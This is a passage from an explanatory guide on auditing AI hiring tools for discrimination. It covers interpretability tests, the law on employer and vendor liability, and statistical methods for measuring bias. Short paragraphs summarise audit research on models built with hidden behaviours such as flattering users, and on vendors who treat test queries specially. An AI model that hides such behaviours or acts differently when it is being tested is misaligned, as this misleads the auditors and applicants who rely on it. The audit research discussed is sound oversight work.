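The employer also needs someone who can design and interpret these experiments. The open-weight model may assess applicants less accurately than the hosted one, in which case using it would improve the explanations but worsen the decisions.

### Supporting one reason for one applicant

Suppose the employer runs the screening tool on an open-weight model and wants to know whether limited payroll experience was the principal reason for an applicant's score of 6. The employer has saved the exact prompt and the model's weights. In this simplified example, the model writes the score immediately, so the employer can read the probability of a 7 or higher from a single run. That probability is 12%.

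To find a direction that represents payroll experience, the employer takes 200 other CVs and writes two versions of each, one with 7 months of experience and one with 24. It subtracts the average activation for the 7-month versions from the average for the 24-month versions to get the direction. It also uses these CVs, rather than the applicant's, to choose the layer and token for the test. Otherwise it could keep trying combinations until one happened to support the reason it expected. The employer repeats the procedure for career breaks.

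Then it moves the applicant's activation by the average difference for experience and lets the model finish. The probability of a 7 or higher might rise to 58%. The same test for the career break might raise it to 27%, while twenty random changes of the same size might leave it between 9% and 15%. These results would support the view that both factors lowered the applicant's score, limited experience more than the career break.

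An employer without access to the activations could have reached the same conclusion by editing the CV and scoring it again, as in the earlier test. That test is also easier to explain in a letter, because it changed facts the applicant can recognise. The internal test becomes harder still if the model writes a few sentences before the score, because the CV may then affect the score through those sentences. The employer has to decide whether to hold them fixed or let the model rewrite them.

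Internal tests can help where the facts on a CV are hard to separate. A thirty-year career is evidence of both long experience and age, so shortening it on the CV changes the evidence for both. With access to the activations, the employer could try to change only the model's representation of age and see whether the score changes. It would need to check that this left the representation of experience intact, which may be impossible if the two overlap.

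An employer can also use internal readings to decide what to test. If a description of the activation mentions a parent returning to work, the employer can try removing the career break from the CV. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) sketches a speculative tool that would compare a model's internal pathways on two CVs differing only in a suspected proxy, such as the name of a university. Matching the CVs this way would make the comparison much easier to interpret.

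### Does a serious audit need internal access?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than access to a model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats that access as the necessary minimum. It points out that input-output tests record how the system behaves and work for any kind of model, but leaves open when auditors need more. The dispute is therefore mostly about which audits need internal access.

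Goyal and colleagues have since measured this for several tasks. In one, which used 1,650 small classifiers, an auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor also had enough computing power. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. The classifiers had five inputs each and were far simpler than a language model reading CVs, but the same reasoning applies to a difference in pass rates between women and men.

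Internal access mattered much more in another task, which was to detect a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance. Detection improved when the auditor also saw the raw score behind each prediction, and improved again with access to the hidden layers. An employer that suspects its vendor of giving test applications special treatment therefore has a stronger case for internal access than one that only wants to compare pass rates.

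Auditors may also need to find problems that nobody has specified in advance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 language models, each with a hidden behaviour such as flattering users. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Adding a second model that generated varied prompts raised this to 58%, the best result among tools that used only inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders added little for any. The investigator sometimes failed to use a tool or to separate useful evidence from noise.

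Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results from internal access in a different test. Their AI investigators found the root cause of one model's misbehaviour more often when they had a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the model's training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual behaviours. An employer checking for discrimination mainly needs to find the behaviour, while the root cause is more useful to whoever retrains the model.

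Internal evidence can make an audit report worse. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 policy passages using different kinds of evidence. Reviewers rated how well the reports tied their claims to the text. The average rating was 4.52 out of 5 when the model received observations about the passage, but 3.25 when it received internal readings from another model instead. When Yoo supplied internal readings that belonged to a different passage, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those included a warning that the evidence was weak. Reports based on both internal readings and observations did better, and reviewers found them slightly more useful than reports based on observations alone.

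A vendor could make the same mistake by attaching feature labels to a bias report when the labels do not support the report's conclusions. An employer that receives such a report should ask what happened to the scores when the vendor changed those features. If the employer mainly wants to know whether the tool disadvantages women, its money is probably better spent on more test applications.

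## The duty to look for bias in a bought system

An employer that suspects its screening tool of disadvantaging women can pay for more test applications, but in most of the United States no statute requires it to. General discrimination law makes the employer liable if the tool discriminates, but lets the employer decide how thoroughly to check for bias. A few newer laws require deployers to investigate, though they differ a good deal in whom they cover and what counts as an investigation.

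### Buying the tool does not shift the liability

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It prohibits disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. In a disparate impact claim, an applicant must first show that a particular practice caused a substantial gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

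In the running example, 20% of women and 30% of men reached the cut-off of 7. The women could easily tie the gap to the score, because nothing else decided who got through. The employer would then have to prove that the cut-off is job-related, for example by showing that people who score 7 do better payroll work than people who score 6. The employer may have no evidence of this beyond the vendor's sales material.

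This claim holds even if another company wrote the software. An employer that delegates hiring to a third party remains liable for discrimination, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), which cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision about pensions. The vendor may agree by contract to reimburse the employer for damages, but the applicant can still sue the employer.

Lenders are in a similar position. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over allegations that it had, among other things, failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact.

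In the EU, an employer's inability to explain its system can count against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a dispute over an opaque pay system, the Court of Justice held that once women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information may help to establish a presumption of discrimination. Neither case involved AI, but a hosted language model is probably harder to understand than Danfoss's pay system was.

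### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case tests whether the vendor is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its recruiting platform, who are not defendants, rejected more than 100 of his applications, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor falls outside the discrimination statutes. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability all define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would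 have no intent to discriminate, so unless the vendor counted as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had argued for agent liability in a brief, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

The theory has limits. Lin wrote that if an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The vendor in the running example looks more like Workday, since its product assesses every CV, although the vendor could reply that the employer set the cut-off. The model provider's position is harder to predict, because it sells a general tool, as the spreadsheet company does, but its model assesses the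 CVs.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate and let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action over age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar at this stage as low. Mobley only had to sufficiently allege that the applicants had faced a common policy, namely Workday's use of its recommendation system to score or screen them.

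Workday next argued that the federal age law protects existing employees from disparate impact but not job applicants. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled the other way (HR Dive, 2026), so an older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may be unable to bring a disparate impact claim under that law.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims under California law proceed even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Such gaps also lowered the payroll applicant's chances in the earlier tests. But the ruling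 is weaker support for the theory than it appears. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday objected only that the plaintiffs had no permission to add the claim, and did not contest whether the allegations were sufficient.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the challenged features, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly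 500 that had not.

This last argument proves little. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures, which Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Roughly 92% of applications therefore ended without an offer, and most applicants would report rejections from both sets of employers whether or not the tools discriminated. The useful test is whether older applicants fared worse relative to younger ones where the features were on. Workday raises a more serious objection to the plaintiffs' case, saying that their expert did not analyse age at all because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages.

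No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims the plaintiffs may pursue, and the next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact

Private lawsuits now matter more because the federal government is abandoning enforcement based on disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop enforcing civil rights laws on that basis. Bloomberg Government reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on checking AI hiring tools for adverse effects.

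The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related.

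The 240 rejected women in the running example would almost certainly lose under that standard, because scoring CVs for payroll experience is plainly a rational way to choose payroll staff and the employer never intended the gap.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and it is hard to reconcile with Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. The constitutional argument deserves more weight. An employer that fears bad statistics may start choosing people by race to improve its numbers, which is itself discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. But a test of likely intent is better suited to judging a biased manager than a language model, because an employer could buy a tool, never check it, and truthfully deny any intention to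 exclude anyone.

Other parts of the government have followed. The Transportation Department announced in June it was rescinding part of its disparate-impact rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department dropped its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, which *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes as a set of best practices for employers. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved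 in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

None of this repeals Title VII. An applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC first, but she can sue if the agency drops it. The disparate-impact claims in *Mobley* have continued throughout the retreat. State law is also unaffected, and some states are adding to it. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), Connecticut has since October 2026 barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

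The practical change is who brings the case. A federal agency could demand an employer's hiring data before anyone knew whether a gap existed, whereas a rejected applicant has only their own rejection letter and usually doesn't know how other applicants fared.

### What the EU AI Act will require of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the general duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems. It will apply to the recruiting tool from December 2027 unless the concession for older products exempts the tool. The employer must use the system and monitor its operation according to the vendor's instructions. Where the employer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

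The input-data duty makes most sense for a bank that feeds its own customer records into a model. The employer cannot choose who applies, but it controls the criteria it enters and perhaps the format in which it accepts CVs. So it should probably check that two-column CVs reach the model with their dates in the right places.

If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor. The act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against women by the tool would probably qualify.

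Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to compare the pass rates of women and men. If the vendor's instructions do not mention such a comparison, an employer could follow them and never notice the ten-percentage-point gap. The reporting duty may discourage it from looking, because a deployer that finds no problem has nothing to report. Discrimination law gives it a reason to look, since the employer remains liable for a gap it failed to notice.

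Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national authority and update the assessment when the facts change.

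This duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, and it covers nearly all the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to screen job applicants is therefore covered, but a private employer with the same tool is usually exempt, even though the act lists recruitment as high-risk. A bank has to assess its credit model but normally not its recruiting software.

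Article 27 requires an assessment but doesn't specify any test. A council could write that older applicants face a risk of unfair rejection, promise to monitor it, and submit the form without having used the system to score any CVs. Supporters can argue that the assessment still makes an organisation consider who might suffer before it has spent money on the system, when declining to buy is easy.

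European employers may have to do something similar before 2027. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The 450 automatic rejections fit that description. The assessment must cover risks to people's rights, and the GDPR's recitals list discrimination as one such risk.

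### Health care

American hospitals have a more direct duty, though only for clinical tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals, clinics and insurers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

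These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but that ruling did not concern section 92.210. Federal departments have been withdrawing related rules throughout 2026, so a hospital should check the current text before assuming that the duties still apply or that they have ended.

The regulation suits a risk formula with a field for race better than it suits a language model. If a hospital uses a model to read clinical notes and suggest who needs urgent follow-up, the notes will mention most patients' age and sex, and often their disabilities, so the hospital would have to treat almost every such tool as one that needs mitigation. A model can also infer race from a name or a neighbourhood, even if no input records it. The general ban on discriminating through such a tool covers this, but the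 duty to identify tools does not clearly cover it.

When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the regulation, it explained that "reasonable" would depend partly on the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. This is fairer to a rural clinic than a fixed test would be, but it makes it hard for any hospital to know when it has done enough.

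### California and Illinois reward testing without requiring it

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make bias testing relevant evidence when someone sues, but they do not require employers to audit their tools. A court can consider how recent and thorough the tests were, their results and what the employer did about them. It can also consider a lack of testing. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years.

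Testing therefore helps the employer in the example only if it is ready to act on the result. If it finds the gap between women and men but keeps the same cut-off, an applicant's lawyer can present the test as proof that it knew about the gap. The state's privacy regulations separately require a risk assessment for automated decisions of this kind, and discrimination is one of the harms a business may consider in that assessment.

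Illinois amended its Human Rights Act with effect from January 2026. An employer violates the act if its use of AI in recruitment or other employment decisions has the effect of discriminating, or if it uses postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. It must also tell people that it is using AI for these purposes. Applicants need not prove that the employer intended to discriminate. The act also covers age, so an older applicant in Chicago who can't bring a federal disparate-impact claim may have a state one.

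Both states leave the method to the employer, which is sensible because tools differ so much. But enforcement depends on someone suspecting discrimination. Claims Journal reports little litigation over AI hiring tools so far, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used one.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

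The law does not set a minimum ratio. If the auditor found a ratio of 0.67 for women, as in the running example, the employer could publish the figure and keep rejecting people at the same cut-off, though anyone who wanted to sue could use the figure as evidence. The audit also does not cover age or disability, which are central to *Mobley*.

An employer can sometimes rely on an audit of pooled data from several of the vendor's customers. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide a disparity at one firm. Suppose the other customers screened 10,000 women and 10,000 men and passed 30% of each. Adding this employer's 300 women and 300 men gives pass rates of 29.7% and 30.0%, a ratio of 0.99. The published audit would show almost no disparity, even though this employer's own ratio was still 0.67.

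Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human conclusion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has one outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

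A year later, Gerchick and colleagues had gathered 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). These are enough to study what auditors publish, but not to determine how many employers comply, because several employers may share one audit and nobody knows how many employers should have one.

A December 2025 audit of enforcement by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

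The penalties could be substantial in theory. Mills gives the maximum as $1,500 per violation per day, so with $500 for the first day, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $546,500. But with two complaints in two years, an employer that expects an embarrassing ratio may well judge that staying silent is cheaper than publishing. The main lesson is that enforcement through complaints works badly when candidates cannot recognise a violation.

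Even so, the audit requirement has an advantage over a general duty to be careful, because it produces a number that outsiders can compare and question. A better version would cover age and disability, require each employer's own figures once it has enough applicants, and make employers register the tools they use, including those they believe to be exempt.

### Colorado tried a duty of care and then repealed it

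Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was broader. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unjustified effects as well as different treatment. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to cover the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

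A deployer that met these requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from some of the paperwork if they did not train the system on their own data.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. The Justice Department later made much the same objection to disparate impact in general. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect.

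The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, contains neither the duty of care nor the annual assessments. It relies on disclosure to individuals and on existing discrimination law.

The case for the 2024 law is that it would have required someone to check for bias. Unlike a rejected applicant, the deployer can see a gap in outcomes between women and men, or could if it recorded applicants' sex. Checking before harm occurs is also better than compensating a few people afterwards.

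The arguments against it are that "reasonable care" would have meant little until courts had decided several cases, and that deployers would have had to assess hosted models they could not inspect. A large company could also have secured the presumption that it took reasonable care by paying consultants for reports. New York's experience suggests that a duty to investigate achieves little if nobody checks whether deployers comply.

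The 2026 law is cheaper to follow and gives individuals something they can use, particularly when the system has a fact wrong, but it is much weaker at finding group bias. It would work better alongside a modest duty to count outcomes by group, which costs an employer with 600 applications very little once it has the data.

The table compares the main duties. General discrimination law applies alongside all of them.

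| Law | Who has the duty | Investigate | Document | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General discrimination law | Employers, lenders and other decision makers | No express duty | No audit report | No separate duty, but liability for discrimination |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations making significant automated decisions | Assess risks beforehand | Impact assessment | Plan measures against the risks |
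| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor, following the vendor's instructions | Keep logs; report risks and serious incidents | Suspend use if the system poses a risk |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit assessors, life and health insurers | Assess risks before first use | Send the results to the authority | Plan what to do if harm occurs |
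| Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies filling jobs in New York City | Yearly independent audit by sex and race | Publish a summary | None |
| California employment regulations | Employers and their agents | None, but testing counts as evidence | Keep data for four years | No separate duty |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers | None | Notify people that AI is in use | No separate duty |
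| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health organisations with federal funding | Identify clinical tools that use protected traits | No express duty | Reasonable efforts for each such tool |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Deployers, with relief for small ones | Yearly impact assessment | Keep assessments; report discrimination | Reasonable care |
| Colorado, 2026 | Deployers | None | Disclose to affected people | No separate duty |

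## How to measure bias without building the model

An employer can look for bias in its screening tool without seeing inside the model. It already has a score for each of its 600 applicants, so it can count how many from each group reached the cut-off. This can reveal a disparate impact but not its cause. If the vendor allows test applications, the employer can also submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. This can reveal different treatment, but because the test applicants are invented, it can't show how the real ones fared.

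### Counting who gets through

Suppose the employer's next vacancy also attracts 600 people, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. The tool advances 120 from group A (30%) and 40 from group B (20%). The impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has proposed withdrawing those guidelines, but auditors and lawyers still use the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb.

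The ratio alone does not tell the employer whether chance could explain the gap. A two-proportion test divides the gap by the standard error it would have if both groups had the same chance of advancing:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall pass rate, 160/600 or 26.7%. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so z is 2.61. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1% of recruitment rounds. The usual threshold is a z of 1.96, which corresponds to 5%. For the 300 women and 300 men in the first round, z is 2.83.

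Suppose a smaller employer has a tenth of the applicants, and advances 12 of 40 from group A and 4 of 20 from group B. The ratio is still 0.67, but z is only 0.83. Two more successful applicants from group B would have closed the gap. The data are compatible with anything from a 33-point gap against group B to a 13-point gap in its favour, so they do not show that the tool is unbiased. The employer needs to combine several hiring rounds before it can conclude much.

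When an employer has many applicants, even a small gap in pass rates can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 30% and 29%, the z-score is 4.9, although the ratio of the pass rates is 0.97. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is small. An audit should therefore report the ratio, the gap in percentage points and the gap's margin of error.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a fraud filter passes 98% of group A and 94% of group B, the ratio of pass rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but the filter stops people in group B three times as often. For a tool that rejects few people, rejection rates are more informative.

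Combining results from different jobs can create a gap between men and women that does not exist in any one job. Suppose a tool passes 60% of applicants for one job and 10% for another, regardless of sex. If 100 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 100 women for the second, the combined pass rates are 52% for men and 18% for women. The employer should calculate the ratio of pass rates separately for each job.

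### Qualifications, errors and why fairness measures conflict

An impact ratio does not account for who was qualified. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 600 CVs from the second vacancy without seeing the scores and decide who meets the job's requirements.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified | 160 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Qualified and advanced | 96 | 24 |
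| Unqualified and advanced | 24 | 16 |
| Share of all applicants who advance | 30% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants who advance | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who advance | 10% | 10% |
| Share of advanced applicants who are qualified | 80% | 60% |

The tool's error rates are the same for both groups, so a qualified person has the same chance of passing in either group. But the groups pass at different rates, and a pass is less reliable for group B. A recruiter who interviews everyone the tool advances will meet more unsuitable candidates from group B and may start to distrust the tool's scores for that group.

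The employer can't fix all of this at once. To advance 30% of group B, it would have to pick 60 people, but only 40 are qualified, so at most 67% of those picked could be qualified, compared with 80% in group A. If it instead advanced the same 24 qualified people from group B and wanted 80% of those advanced to be qualified, it could advance only six unqualified people. An unqualified applicant would then have a 4% chance of advancing in group B and a 10% chance in group A. A useful tool can equalise the last three rows of the table only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants, or if it never advances an unqualified one.

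Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters for the decision. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, decline to prescribe an outcome such as the 80% ratio for general-purpose models because fairness depends on context. For hiring, the most useful addition to the ratio is probably the share of qualified applicants who advance, since a qualified person who is turned away has the strongest complaint. This share also bears on whether the employer can defend the cut-off as job-related.

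This measure is only as reliable as the judgement of who is qualified. If the recruiters count only unbroken employment as experience, they will mark down the same women as the tool did, and the error rates will look equal. Using later job performance instead doesn't solve the problem, because the employer observes it only for people it hired. In a cheaper version, recruiters read a random sample of 100 rejected CVs from each group.

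### Overlapping groups and later stages

Pass rates can look equal when counted separately by sex and by race, even though a group defined by both does badly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women pass. Men and women each have a pass rate of 25%, as do white and Black applicants, but Black women pass only two-thirds as often as Black men.

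Auditors can check every combination of characteristics for bias, as New York City's audits do for sex and race, but the groups shrink quickly. Splitting 600 applicants by two sexes, seven ethnic categories and two age bands leaves an average of 21 people in each combination, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

Small gaps can also compound from stage to stage. If the employer hires 12 of the 120 people who advanced from group A and 2 of the 40 from group B, the ratio at the interview stage is 0.5. Over the whole process, 3% of group A and 1% of group B get a job, a ratio of 0.33. A later stage can cancel out an earlier gap, but that does not necessarily protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process.

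### When nobody recorded race or disability

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group, and many deployers don't have it. American employers generally may not ask about disability before offering a job, and Regulation B stops lenders from asking about race except in certain cases such as home loans. An employer can usually invite applicants to state their ethnicity on a separate form, which it keeps from both the recruiter and the tool. Some people will leave the form blank, and they may differ from those who answer.

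People can have good reasons for leaving demographic questions blank. Raman and colleagues want deployers to collect group labels because they help find where a system performs badly, but warn that disclosure can be dangerous for some people, such as noncitizens and queer people. Guessing the labels can expose the same people to surveillance. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and keeping it, and the staff who analyse it, separate from the rest of the organisation.

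Auditors who lack labels often estimate them. The best-known method combines an applicant's surname with where she lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people who share a woman's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that 0.4% of group B and 0.1% of group A live in her area. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.0024 for B and 0.0004 for A, so the estimated probability that she belongs to group B is 0.0024/0.0028, or 86%.

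Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap. In the earlier example, the pass rates were 30% for group A and 20% for group B. If the estimate puts 80% of each group in the right category, and its errors are unrelated to the scores, the 240 people labelled as group B include 80 from group A. The pass rate is then 23.3% for those labelled as group B and 28.9% for those labelled as group A. Mislabelling alone raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.81, just above the four-fifths line.

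Errors in estimating group membership can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose group A has a pass rate of 30%, and group B has 200 members. The method correctly classifies only the 100 who live in segregated neighbourhoods, where the pass rate is 10%, and puts the other 100, who pass at 30%, in group A. The estimated ratio of B's pass rate to A's is then 0.33, half its true value. An employer that relies on estimates should check them against applicants who have stated their group. Surnames and addresses are of little use for identifying disability, but the dates on a CV often indicate approximate age.

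### What the EU now allows

In the EU, the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer can compare women with men without an exception, but it needs one to compare ethnic groups, or disabled applicants with others. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines the resulting conflict between data protection and anti-discrimination law.

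According to Orrick, the AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced this with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems. The recitals to the EU regulation describe detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, and give the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences that effectively exclude certain groups. Article 4a is not in the postponed sections, so the employer can already rely on it. The employer also doesn't need to decide yet whether its tool is high-risk, because the article applies either way.

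*Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the full conditions. Processing the sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The employer must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access to it, and record why it was needed. No other party may receive or access the data. The employer must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

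The first condition favours testing with invented CVs before using real people's data. The employer can respond that invented CVs do not reveal a disparate impact on actual applicants. The ban on access by other parties is more difficult, because it appears to stop the employer from sending the data to the vendor and may rule out an ordinary external audit. To avoid this problem, the employer could run software supplied by the auditor and send back only the totals. Article 4a also expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer that does not want to look for it can choose not to collect the data.

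### Sending the model matched applications

A matched-input test avoids missing labels because the tester chooses the group. It adapts an older experiment in which researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such experiment, with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

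Suppose the employer takes 1,000 CVs and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. In 60 pairs only the man reaches the cut-off, in 30 only the woman does, and in the other 910 the result is the same for both. The gap is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Applied to these 90 flips, the McNemar test described earlier gives

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

This is clearly significant for a single comparison. A common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, lowers the result to 9.3. If the employer tested only 100 pairs, and six flipped one way and three the other, the uncorrected statistic would be 1, which is too small to support a conclusion.

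Testing matched pairs is much more sensitive than counting real outcomes, because the two applicants in each pair have the same qualifications. An employer would need about 1,750 real applicants in each group for a gap between pass rates of 30% and 27% to reach statistical significance.

The employer should also score the same CVs twice under the same name. If 70 of the 1,000 results change, most of the 90 flips are probably noise. Random flips should split about evenly between the two directions, so they don't explain a 60–30 split, but they make a real bias harder to detect. Scoring every version several times and comparing the averages reduces the noise. With five runs of each version, 1,000 pairs take 10,000 calls.

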